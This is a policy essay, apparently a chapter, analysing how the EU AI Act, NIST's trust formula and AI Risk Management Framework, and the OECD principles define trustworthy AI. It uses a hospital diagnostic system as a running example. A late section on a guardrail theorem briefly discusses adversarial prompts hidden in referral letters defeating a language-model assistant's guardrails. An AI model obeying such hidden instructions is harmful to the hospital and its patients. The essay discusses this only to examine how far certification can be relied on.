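Laux and colleagues argue that the EU has reduced trustworthiness to the acceptability of risk. In its proposal, the Commission banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and required the risks that remained in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". On their reading, this draws a bright line between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The idea of acceptable risk was absent from the White Paper, but the expert group had used it. In its trial checklist, for example, the group asked developers whether they could tell if a system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions".

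The charge is an interpretation, since the Act doesn't say that "trustworthy" means "acceptable". The Act also requires the company's system to keep logs, come with instructions and allow for human oversight, however low the company thinks the risk is. But these requirements don't settle how many missed tumours are too many. That question falls under Article 9, where the adopted text still has the wording that Laux and colleagues criticised, so their argument holds on this point.

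What policy writers mean by trust can be analysed in terms of its subject, object and role. The subject is whoever does the trusting, such as a citizen or a public servant. The object is what they trust: people, institutions or technology. The role is the place of trust in an explanation. Trust can be a cause, as when people use a service because they trust it, or an effect, as when an inspection leads them to trust it.

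In the hospital, the patient and the doctor are different subjects. The doctor can compare the system's ratings with biopsy results over several months, and the patient may be trusting the doctor to have done so. The patient's trust may also have several objects. If the hospital replaced the doctor with a screen, she might still trust the software but no longer trust the hospital.

The Commission needs regulation to create trust, which must then lead people to adopt AI. Laux and colleagues point out that research on risk has found that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are correlated, but has not settled which comes first. If trust in institutions comes first, citizens would have to trust the Act and its enforcers before the Act could lead them to trust AI. None of the 33 empirical papers in their review of research on trust and public-sector AI had studied EU citizens.

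They were writing about the 2021 proposal and AI in public institutions, so their remaining three criticisms need to be checked against the Act as adopted and amended.

One criticism is that the judgment of acceptability rests largely with developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. Smuha and others made a similar criticism in 2021. It still applies to most Annex III uses, where the provider judges the risk and then checks its own work. It applies less to the patient's system, because a notified body reviews the company's judgment. But Laux and colleagues also object to leaving the matter to experts, and a notified body is a group of experts.

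They also object that the proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and authorities, but none for the people whom AI systems assess, such as patients. The adopted Act partly fixes this. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act's rules complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of high-risk AI, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when such systems are used in decisions about them.

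These last two rights cover only the uses in Annex III. A jobseeker rejected with the help of a sorting program may have both. The patient has neither under the Act, because her system is high-risk as a medical device, although medical and data protection law may give her similar rights. She can complain, but the Act gives neither her nor the jobseeker any say in which risks are acceptable, which is the question Laux and colleagues care about most.

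The last charge is that the EU treats trustworthiness as a yes-or-no status, when it is really a continuing process of checking, communicating and answering for mistakes, so it is futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on sale. This seems partly unfair. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs for the system's whole life, and the proposal had similar wording. A significant change to the design also requires a new assessment. But outsiders see only a CE marking, which is either there or not. If the hospital buys new scanners and the system starts missing more tumours, the company may spend months doing everything Article 9 requires to find out why, while the marking looks the same.

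### Marks in place of knowledge

Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, read the Act more favourably. They start from digital health, where nobody has the time or knowledge to assess everything they depend on. In their account, the Act divides this work among companies, hospitals, national authorities and EU bodies, whose checks serve as "proxies of trustworthiness" for everyone else. A patient doesn't need to understand the software if its risk class, assessment and oversight are a good enough substitute. Trustworthiness then belongs to the environment as a whole and need not be a trait of the software or of any one person.

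This picture is realistic, and it fits O'Neill's point that everyone has to stop checking somewhere. People treat drinking water and lifts in much the same way. But the mark is useful only as long as it reliably indicates trustworthiness. If notified bodies were lenient or authorities were understaffed, the mark would look the same and the patient would have no way of telling.

Ho and Caals also give an example that counts against relying on proxies alone. Someone might find a hospital's procedures complete and up to date, and consider the hospital reliable, yet not trust it because they doubt that the staff care about patients or follow the procedures faithfully. A conformity assessment could establish most of what concerns procedures and reliability, but it would provide much less information about whether the staff care.

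They accept that the usual proxies are inadequate while companies are still testing a system in real conditions, and say that trust at that stage has to be "participatory", with the people involved cooperating more closely. Their point has since become more relevant to hospitals, because the Omnibus extended the Act's rules on real-world testing to products such as medical devices.

Unver's *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) criticises the Act for these same features. Unver argues that the EU has turned trust into "trustworthiness as compliance", which a company can document and an auditor can verify. In Unver's view, trust engineered by experts replaces trust between people, which creates a "trust gap" between the trust that systems are designed to merit and the trust that people feel. Unver proposes participation as the remedy, for example through citizens' panels on AI oversight and a role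 for civil society in writing standards and certifying products.

The word "displaced" may be too strong in the hospital example. The Act doesn't stop the patient from trusting her doctor, and it requires the hospital to keep a competent person in charge of oversight. A gap between trustworthiness and felt trust also isn't always a problem that regulators should fix. If the system is good and the patient is wary of it, getting a second opinion is little trouble for her. Unver's argument is more persuasive about the acceptability judgment. Engineers have no special expertise in whether faster results for everyone are worth missing more tumours in one group, and a panel of patients could reasonably help to decide that, though it couldn't determine whether the software finds tumours.

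Other critics want the law to do more to build trust directly. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* argues that trust in health care depends on relationships among patients, providers and regulators, and that risk classification misses these relationships. It proposes a bill of rights for AI. *Beyond Digital Pessimism* makes a similar case about EU digital law in general and recommends positive duties, including a duty of loyalty to consumers. That duty would bring the company closer to what Baier meant by good will, since the patient could expect the company to put her interests first, though a court would still have to enforce the duty.

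Chiara Toscano, whose essay appears with Unver's in Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues' *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (2025), defends almost the opposite approach. Writing about workplaces, Toscano argues that the EU should build distrust of companies into its institutions, because people can trust AI only if the law is sceptical on their behalf. This may best describe how the Act would help the patient. If an inspector assumes that the company might cut corners, the patient can go home without having to assume it herself. On this account, though, her trust belongs with the inspector, and she only relies on the company.

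### Standards that are still being written

The Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but the articles don't set a maximum miss rate for a system that detects tumours. The EU leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards organizations. For AI these are mainly CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Companies don't have to use the standards, but they have a strong reason to. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains that a system developed in line with a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard deals with.

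The patient therefore also depends on the committee that writes the testing standard. If that standard is weak, a company can follow it honestly and a notified body can check compliance competently, but the system may still be poor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each standard before citing it, so the patient depends on that review too.

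Most of the standards are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counted 18 published documents from the joint AI committee and 35 still under development. Only some of them are meant to support the Act directly. The state of three that are shows how far the work has got:

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal in October |
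| prEN 18228 | Risk management | A draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the records a system keeps of its operation | A draft, with publication expected on 30 May 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first of these standards as a milestone, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a company organizes its work, so a company could follow it and still have a system that misses too many tumours. The draft standard in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) matters more for the acceptability judgment because it covers the process in which companies make that judgment. The logging standard was also still at the comment stage, according to iTeh Standards' listing, *prEN 18229-1*.

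The standards organizations CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025 to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if members respond positively to a draft, the organizations skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The first version of a standard could therefore take legal effect with known objections unanswered. The organizations describe the change as exceptional and temporary.

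Civil society already takes some part in the process, as Unver proposes. The consumer organization ANEC helped with the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the public can't easily see how the committees reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the European Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, and the Commission replied by describing its own review of finished standards. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

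### The postponed duties

The missing standards are one reason the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both the company's duties and the hospital's. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The legislators also cited member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

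One argument for waiting is that assessing conformity without finished standards or properly prepared inspectors could produce marks that offer little assurance but that people would trust anyway. Raposo (2026) criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time without fixing this.

A patient who has a scan in December 2026 is protected by medical device law, but not by the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight. Under medical device law, a notified body will normally have checked the software. If her doctor tells her the software is safe because Europe has an AI Act, the doctor is mistaken, and any extra trust she places in the software for that reason is misplaced. She can't discover the mistake from the CE marking, which looks the same whether or not the assessment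 included the AI Act's requirements.

Not every system will have to comply in August 2028. If the company has sold at least one unit of a type and model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but this deadline may or may not apply to a public hospital's software. A company could therefore face a full assessment for improving its system, while a competitor avoids one by leaving an older, less accurate design unchanged. In 2029, two hospitals might use systems with the same mark even though only one of the systems had passed an assessment under the AI Act.

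The requirements may also change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where some AI Act duties can be limited because product laws, including the one on medical devices, already give equivalent protection. Until then, even the company cannot be sure what its declaration of conformity will have to cover.

### The four answers

1. **What does the definition call trustworthy?** AI, though the Act contains no definition of "trustworthy". In practice, a high-risk system counts as trustworthy if it meets the Act's requirements and its remaining risk has been judged acceptable. The official object of trust is the system.

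2. **Who bears the duties?** Mainly the provider, and to a lesser extent the deployer. Notified bodies and national authorities have duties of their own, which they did not have under the expert group's Guidelines. Most breaches by a provider or deployer can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so once the duties apply the patient can at least rely on the company's fear of fines.

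3. **Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?** The provider produces nearly all of it before the sale. A notified body that the company has chosen and paid checks it for the patient's system, while for most Annex III uses the provider checks its own evidence. Authorities can demand to see it later. The patient can complain to them, but she has no right under the Act to see the evidence herself.

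4. **Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?** In the White Paper, citizens' trust, so that they take up AI. Article 1 keeps uptake as an aim alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The legislators did not say which aim should give way when a patient would rather not have the system used on her scan, and the Act gives her no right to refuse it.

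## NIST: from a formula for user trust to a list of system characteristics

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Its best-known official account of trustworthy AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but can't fine a company or take a diagnostic system off the market. In a 2021 draft report, NIST treated trust as dependent on the user's perceptions. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy and has much less to do with anyone's perceptions.

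### Trust as a perception

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a NIST draft numbered NISTIR 8332, began with the psychology of the person who trusts and drew on earlier research into automation. B. M. Muir, an early researcher in that field, had pointed out that some people used automated banking machines and others didn't, although the machines were the same for everybody, so the difference had to lie in the people. In later experiments, operators could report how much they trusted an automated system. Their answers varied sensibly with the system's properties, and those who trusted it more tended to use it more.

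Engineers had been using "trustworthy" to mean that a system can be relied on. Stanton and Jensen trace the word's use in computing to a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that customers should always be able to rely on the company's systems. They also quote a technical standard that defines trustworthiness as an item's "ability to perform as and when required". They thought that engineers needed such definitions, but that a system could meet every requirement and still not win its users' trust.

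They proposed this formula for a user's trust:

$$T(u,s,a) = UTP(u) \times PST(u,s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $s$ is the system, and $a$ is the context in which the system acts. $T$ is the user's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. $UTP$, or User Trust Potential, is the user's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age and experience. A user with a $UTP$ of 0 distrusts every AI system. $PST$, or Perceived System Trustworthiness, is how trustworthy this system seems to this user in this context. It has two factors of its own:

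$$PST = UX \times PTT$$

$UX$ stands for user experience, which is mainly a usability score. $PTT$, or Perceived Technical Trustworthiness, is a sum over nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy.

$$PTT = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c \, s_c \qquad p_c = \frac{q_c}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} q_i} \qquad s_c = \frac{m_c}{r_a}$$

For each characteristic $c$, the user gives a rating $q_c$ of how much it matters in this context. Dividing $q_c$ by the sum of all nine ratings gives a weight, $p_c$, which Stanton and Jensen call pertinence. The system's measured score on the characteristic is $m_c$, and $r_a$ is the risk the user perceives in the context, from 1 to 10. Dividing $m_c$ by $r_a$ gives $s_c$, or sufficiency, which expresses how good the score is for a task with that level of risk.

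### A doctor's trust, worked out

In Stanton and Jensen's main example, which resembles the case of the patient with the shadow on her lung, a doctor in a critical care unit uses an AI system for diagnosis and rates the risk at 10. The table shows the doctor's ratings, the system's scores, and two sets of weights, one printed in the draft and one calculated from the draft's formula.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating ($q_c$) | Weight as printed | Weight by the formula ($p_c$) | System's score ($m_c$) | Contribution at risk 10 ($p_c s_c$) |
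|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 90% | 0.0125 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 95% | 0.0132 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 85% | 0.0118 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 100% | 0.0046 |
| Security | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 99% | 0.0046 |
| Explainability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 75% | 0.0115 |
| Safety | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 85% | 0.0131 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 0% | 0 |
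| Privacy | 2 | 0.03 | 0.031 | 80% | 0.0025 |
| Total | 65 | 0.98 | 1 | | 0.074 |

The printed weights are wrong. Nine divided by 65 is 0.138, but the draft gives 0.1238 in one place and 0.12 in another, and the printed column doesn't add up to 1. The error barely changes the total, which is 0.074 with the correct weights and 0.073 with the printed ones. Stanton and Jensen did not calculate this total or assign the doctor values for $UTP$ or $UX$. If both were at their maximum of 1, her trust in the system would be 0.074.

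If the doctor had first put the risk at 5, her trust would have been 0.147. If she then read about a lawsuit over a missed tumour and raised her estimate to 10, her trust would fall by half, although the software had not changed. People reasonably want better evidence when more is at stake, and a score of 90% is much better for recommending songs than for diagnosing patients. But $r_a$ is the risk as the doctor perceives it. A doctor who underestimates the danger will trust the same system more, and by this formula that is not a mistake.

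The usability score has a similar effect. If the company redesigned the screens and $UX$ rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the doctor's trust would double even if the system didn't find any more tumours. So the formula might help to predict whether a user falls into the trusting or non-trusting column of the earlier table, but it can't show whether the system deserves trust.

The formula also produces some odd results. At risk 10, a system that scored 100% on all nine characteristics would have a $PTT$ of only 0.1, so even the most trusting doctor could barely trust it. Because $PTT$ is a sum, good scores also make up for bad ones. If the system's accuracy fell to zero and its other scores stayed the same, its $PTT$ would fall by less than a fifth.

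It would be unfair to read too much into these results, because Stanton and Jensen called the formula illustrative, warned against reading trust literally as a probability, and listed how to rate risk as an open question. When NIST (2021) announced the draft in May, Stanton said the model came from other people's research and asked for suggestions on how to test it experimentally. A different scale for risk would change the figure of 0.1, but the halving would remain as long as the formula divides by risk.

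Stanton and Jensen closely followed Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust in organizations, which separates trust from perceived risk and holds that people take a chance on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Stanton and Jensen endorsed this distinction but then made risk a divisor in their formula for trust, so using their $T$ in the older model would count the same risk twice.

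### Who is missing from the formula

The formula has terms for a user, a system and a context, but none for the company that built the system, the hospital that bought it or the regulator that allowed it on the market. Stanton and Jensen discussed regulation in their review of earlier research, including a distinction between "trust that" a party will do something and "trust in" that party. Rules can produce the first without the second, and may even make people suspicious that the party would behave badly without them. In the formula, however, a regulator could affect trust only indirectly, for example by lowering the risk the doctor perceives.

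The missing terms matter most for the system's scores. If the company measured the 90% accuracy on patients who were easy to diagnose, the doctor might reasonably discount the figure, but the formula uses 90% no matter who measured it. Stanton and Jensen expected standards and guidelines from NIST's groups to govern these measurements, so a doctor who relied on the scores would also be relying on NIST and on whoever applied its methods.

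The equation also leaves out the patient. In their abstract, Stanton and Jensen describe the user as "the human affected by the AI", but in the medical example the user is the doctor, and a wrong diagnosis affects the patient most. In its comments to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2021), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, argued that the equation poorly represents cases in which one person uses a system on behalf of another. It said User Trust Potential should cover both the doctor and the patient, since some patients trust their doctors less than others do.

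That criticism is correct, but fixing the problem would be harder than adding a second person to $UTP$. The patient may trust her doctor partly because the doctor is suspicious of the software and checks every rating. Multiplying the doctor's low trust in the system by the patient's high trust in the doctor would then make no sense. The patient's object of trust is different from the doctor's, so she would need her own formula.

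The Future of Life Institute also asked NIST to add "loyalty" to the characteristics, defining a loyal system as one that successfully serves or adopts someone's goals and interests. A diagnostic system loyal to the hospital might keep the cost of care down, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the doctor's liability. The institute wanted the system to be loyal to the patient. Loyalty covers the conflicts of interest that the formula leaves out, but it assigns them to the software, even though the company decides what the software optimizes and the hospital decides whether to buy it. The institute partly acknowledged this when it wrote that AI systems have no self-interest of their own and that society has to define whom they obey. It raised loyalty again in its comments on the first draft of the Risk Management Framework, but the final list of characteristics does not include it.

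### From perceptions to characteristics

NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023, effective immediately, and gave no reason in the notice. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, dates the release of version 1.0 of the Framework to 26 January. The agency had already started work on the Framework in 2021, and more than 240 organizations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST.

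NIST changed how it classified accountability in the papers that led up to the Framework. Its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a discussion paper that cites Stanton and Jensen, divided the sources of risk into three groups. Engineers can measure technical attributes, such as accuracy, more or less automatically. Socio-technical attributes, such as safety and explainability, depend on human judgement. The paper gives the example of the FDA, which convenes panels of experts to set safety standards for innovative medical devices, a process that has social influences. The third group, guiding principles, consists of broad social values that nobody can measure consistently across fields. NIST put accountability in this group and connected it with who is responsible if something goes wrong.

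| NIST document | Status of accountability |
|---|---|
| Draft report on user trust, March 2021 | One of nine characteristics of a system; 0% in the medical example |
| Taxonomy, October 2021 | A guiding principle, concerned with the responsible party |
| First draft of the Framework, March 2022 | A guiding principle |
| Framework 1.0, January 2023 | Half of a characteristic of AI systems, "accountable and transparent" |

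The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) still had the three groups. One reader, Chris McClean, objected to its list of characteristics in a margin comment, noting that people expect an AI system to respect their privacy but don't expect the system to be private. McClean admitted that the point was small, but it also applies to accountability. People want somebody to answer for what an AI system does, and calling the system accountable doesn't establish who should.

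### The seven characteristics

In the final version NIST dropped the three groups. The Framework's chapter on trustworthiness, available separately as NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions
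- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or fails gracefully
- accountable and transparent: information about the system and its outputs is available, and people can seek redress
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: its design helps to protect people's information and autonomy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

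NIST took several of the definitions from international standards. It made validity and reliability the base for the rest, so a diagnostic system that is usually wrong can't be trustworthy however secure it is. It also said that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Stanton and Jensen had used a sum instead, so their medical system, which scored 0% for accountability, lost only that characteristic's contribution. On a strict reading of the Framework, the same zero would make the whole system untrustworthy.

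NIST did not apply the rule strictly. It added that not all the characteristics matter in every setting and that organizations usually have to trade some off against others. A hospital, for instance, might accept a less explainable system because it finds more tumours. The Framework has no formula for this choice. NIST leaves the metrics and their thresholds to human judgement, and wants organizations to resolve the trade-offs transparently and justifiably. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act leaves a similar judgement to the company, but a notified body may review it.

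Two statements in the chapter suggest that NIST wasn't thinking only of software. One is that all the characteristics are "socio-technical system attributes". This could mean attributes of the whole sociotechnical system, including the hospital, or attributes of the AI system that have a social side. On the first reading, the patient can't learn whether the system is trustworthy without learning about her hospital. On the second, trustworthiness still belongs to the product, and the hospital only affects it.

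There is more support for the second reading. The 2021 taxonomy used "socio-technical" for attributes of AI systems that require human judgement. The Framework's *Executive Summary* (NIST, 2023) defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system and calls such systems socio-technical because societal dynamics and human behaviour influence them. People can influence a system without being part of it. But NIST also ties the characteristics to organizational behaviour and to the decisions of the people who build and oversee the system, and it can be hard to tell whether these people only influence the system or belong to it. If radiologists stop checking scans that the software has rated as harmless, the hospital will miss more tumours, but whether the AI system has become less safe depends on whether its definition includes the radiologists.

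The other statement is that trustworthiness is "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum". NIST doesn't explain "social" further. The word may mean that people decide what counts as accurate or safe enough, which fits the instructions about thresholds. It may also mean that a system's trustworthiness depends on how people behave around it, which fits the passage about organizations. Either reading is hard to reconcile with a label that a company could attach to its software before selling it, because the label would leave out who set the threshold and what the hospital does with the product.

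### Can a system be accountable?

NIST's discussion of accountability is mostly about transparency. The Framework states that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency, then describes the information people should have: what data went into the system, what the system is for, and who made which decisions. Without this information, nobody could ask sensible questions about a missed tumour. But the Framework doesn't name a forum, in Bovens's sense, that could ask them and impose consequences.

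The passage also describes accountability in terms of both people and systems. NIST writes that readers seeking accountability for a system's outcomes should consider the role of "AI actors", meaning the organizations and people active in the system's life cycle. A few sentences later, it says that good organizational practices can lead to "more accountable systems".

Suppose the company that sold the diagnostic system goes bankrupt, and the hospital keeps running the software. The software is as accurate as before and its logs are intact, but the system is less accountable because the patient can no longer get an answer or compensation from the people who decided to leave older women out of the tests.

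The phrase "accountable system" can still be meaningful. A fridge can be under warranty, although the warranty is a promise by its manufacturer and ends if the manufacturer disappears. Similarly, an AI system could count as accountable if it keeps the right records and somebody is obliged to answer for it. This is probably the most sensible way to read NIST. An engineer examining the system could then confirm only that it keeps the right records, and a buyer would have to check contracts, laws and the company's finances for the rest.

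In Stanton and Jensen's example, a doctor gives accountability the top rating because she will have to take full responsibility for the diagnosis. The system scores 0% on accountability. The draft doesn't explain this score, but it seems natural, since the doctor is the one who will have to answer for the diagnosis. Under the formula, the zero lowers her trust in the system, but her patient may find it reassuring that the doctor carries the responsibility.

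### Four jobs for organizations

The second half of the Framework describes what to do, and here the software is no longer the main subject. NIST divides the work into four functions, all of which belong to organizations:

- **Govern.** The organization sets policies for handling AI risks and decides who is responsible for what. The hospital might name a radiologist who can suspend the diagnostic system.
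- **Map.** It establishes what the system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. The hospital might find that many of its patients are older than those in the company's tests.
- **Measure.** It assesses and tracks these risks, for instance by comparing the system's ratings with biopsy results for older women.
- **Manage.** It decides which risks to deal with first and how, which may mean changing the routine or giving up the system.

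Governing applies to the whole organization and every stage, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. The first item under Govern, as it appears in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), calls for transparent and effective policies and practices "across the organization" for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. A company could do this well and still produce a poor diagnostic system, perhaps because good training data don't exist. NIST makes the modest claim that managing risks will "help to enhance trustworthiness", which is probably true.

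The AI actors here include the company, the hospital and probably the doctor. NIST makes them jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is appropriate for a given purpose. This arrangement allows for the fact that the company can't foresee everything the hospital will do, but it also risks what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, since each actor can say that the decision was a joint one. The patient is not an AI actor. In the 2022 draft she would have belonged to the general public, which NIST considered most likely to experience the effects of AI directly and which also had the least control over it.

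The Framework is voluntary. In the 2022 draft, NIST warned that it was not a checklist and that nobody should use it "in any way to certify an AI system". A salesman who told the hospital that NIST had found the diagnostic system trustworthy would be making a false claim. At most, the company could say that it had followed the Framework, and the hospital would have to ask how it had done so.

### The Framework since 2023

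NIST has added to version 1.0. In July 2024, for example, it published a profile on generative AI, which is a guide to applying the Framework in that area. Version 1.0 is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could affect how the new version describes fairness, since version 1.0 discusses equity under that heading. Even if the description changes, the company would still have a reason to test its system on older women, because a system that misses more tumours in one group is less valid for that group.

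*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published in April 2026, outlines a new profile for critical infrastructure. It begins by stating that the use of AI in such high-stakes settings relies on "AI systems being worthy of trust", so the official object of trust is still the system. But the profile would also help operators, the organizations that run the infrastructure, tell developers and suppliers what they require of a trustworthy system. A hospital using the profile this way could contractually require its supplier to report miss rates separately for women over 65. The hospital would then have the evidence it asked for, or a legal claim if the supplier didn't provide it.

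This gives the buyer a role that the Framework only implies, although the patient still depends on how well the hospital negotiates. As of June 2026, NIST's page for the profile offered the *Concept Note* and a mailing list for people who wanted to contribute, but no draft. The newest related draft, the "TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems", is about testing and is separate from the revision of the Risk Management Framework. NIST was collecting comments on it in autumn 2026.

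An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST now titles its list *Trustworthy and responsible SI*, though the seven characteristics are the same. A modest program that rates chest scans therefore falls under the heading of trustworthy super intelligence, which might lead a patient to expect too much of it.

### A proof about guardrails

Even a thorough assessment describes a system at one moment, and a mathematical result published by a NIST scientist in May 2026 bears on how long such an assessment can remain valid. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves that no finite set of guardrails, the rules that stop an AI system from producing prohibited output, is robust against every possible adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a system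 built on a finite number of rules can't prove every mathematical truth. When NIST described the result in June, it concluded that developers should give up "one and done" security and keep monitoring and updating their systems.

Vassilev's proof means that if the hospital used a language-model assistant to summarize referral letters, no inspector could truthfully certify that its guardrails would withstand every attack that might be hidden in a letter. An inspector could still certify that the assistant resisted ten thousand known attacks on the day of the test. That would be somewhat useful, because the proof shows that a successful attack exists but not how to find it.

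The proof alone doesn't show that monitoring is better, because the guardrails are still a finite set after each update and the theorem still applies to them. Vassilev's case for continuous work also relies on an economic argument. If defenders keep looking for weaknesses, repair them quickly and limit the damage from successful attacks, finding new weaknesses may become too expensive for most attackers. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about costs that could prove wrong if attackers get cheaper tools.

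The theorem also does not apply directly to the system that rated the patient's scan, which takes images rather than instructions in ordinary language. A simpler reason not to rely on a single check of that system is that the data behind AI systems can change over time and affect their trustworthiness, as NIST had already noted in 2023. This may happen when a hospital replaces its scanners.

For both kinds of system, users come to depend less on the product and more on the people who maintain it. A hospital that buys a language-model assistant needs the company to stay in business and keep looking for attacks after the sale. The hospital can inspect the product before it pays, but it has to trust the company to remain diligent or secure that diligence by contract. Monitoring is also less mature than the word "continuous" may suggest. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on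 deployed AI systems, describe the best practices and validated methods for monitoring them as nascent.

### The four answers

1. **What does the definition call trustworthy?** In the Framework, an AI system that has the seven characteristics to a degree that suits its context. NIST calls these characteristics socio-technical and trustworthiness a social concept, but the system remains the official object of trust. In the withdrawn draft, what counted was how trustworthy the system seemed to its user.

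2. **Who bears the duties?** Organizations and people who design, develop, deploy or use AI, jointly and voluntarily. The company and the hospital both have work to do under the Framework, but neither breaks a federal law by ignoring it. The regulator that allowed the diagnostic system on the market has no particular role.

3. **Who produces the evidence, and who checks it?** The organization does both, unless it invites someone else or a customer insists. NIST supplies methods and vocabulary but doesn't inspect products. The profile for critical infrastructure may encourage more buyers to insist, which would help a patient only if her hospital understood the answers.

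4. **Whose trust do the authors seek, and for what purpose?** Stanton and Jensen sought the user's trust so that large parts of the population would accept AI. In the Framework, NIST expects better risk management to enhance trustworthiness and "in turn, cultivate public trust". Stanton and Jensen had warned against assuming that step, since people don't automatically trust a system that deserves it. Sheh and Stanley want operators to have more confidence to deploy AI, and the NIST programme responsible for this work now aims to strengthen trust, speed up adoption and extend American pre-eminence. A patient who wants the hospital to wait for better tests would be slowing down the second of these aims, even if her caution were well placed.

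## OECD principles and ISO standards: certifying a product or an organization

NIST took several of its definitions from ISO and IEC, two bodies that write international technical standards. Unlike NIST's Framework, one of their AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001, leads to a certificate. Through the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, governments had already asked for international standards on trustworthy AI.

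### Whom the OECD addresses

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in 2024, contains the OECD AI Principles. It defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors", but not "trustworthy". Its most prominent phrase, "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", applies "trustworthy" to the technology and treats stewardship as the responsibility of people.

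Most of the principles are also about people. AI actors should respect human rights and provide information about their systems. Only the principle on robustness, security and safety starts with what AI systems should be like, but the OECD also wants "mechanisms" for overriding or repairing a harmful system, and people have to set these up. The principle on well-being addresses all stakeholders, which the OECD defines to include everyone whom AI affects. Read literally, it means that the patient with the shadow on her lung should also "proactively engage" in stewardship.

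The accountability principle is clearer about who has to act. It begins, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", and also makes them accountable for respecting the other principles, depending on each actor's role, the context and the state of the art. As in NIST's Framework, the AI actors include the company that made the diagnostic system, the hospital and probably the doctor. The OECD assigns accountability to people and organizations, which avoids the difficulty NIST created by making it half of a characteristic of AI systems.

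The principle doesn't say to whom AI actors are accountable, however. Since 2024 it has also called for them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond "to inquiry", but it doesn't specify who has a right to inquire. The OECD's explanation of the principle, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, distinguishes accountability from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences. There, accountability means that actors can explain their decisions and, if something goes wrong, act to get a better outcome in future. The company could do all this by explaining the missed tumour and retraining the software, but Bovens would want a forum that could also impose consequences.

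The principle is also not legally binding. OECD recommendations are political commitments that adhering governments are expected to do their best to follow. According to JD Supra's legal analysis *AI Watch*, whether AI actors have to comply depends on how each state implements the principles. This may be why AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the text as applying primarily to governments, although most of the principles describe what AI actors should do.

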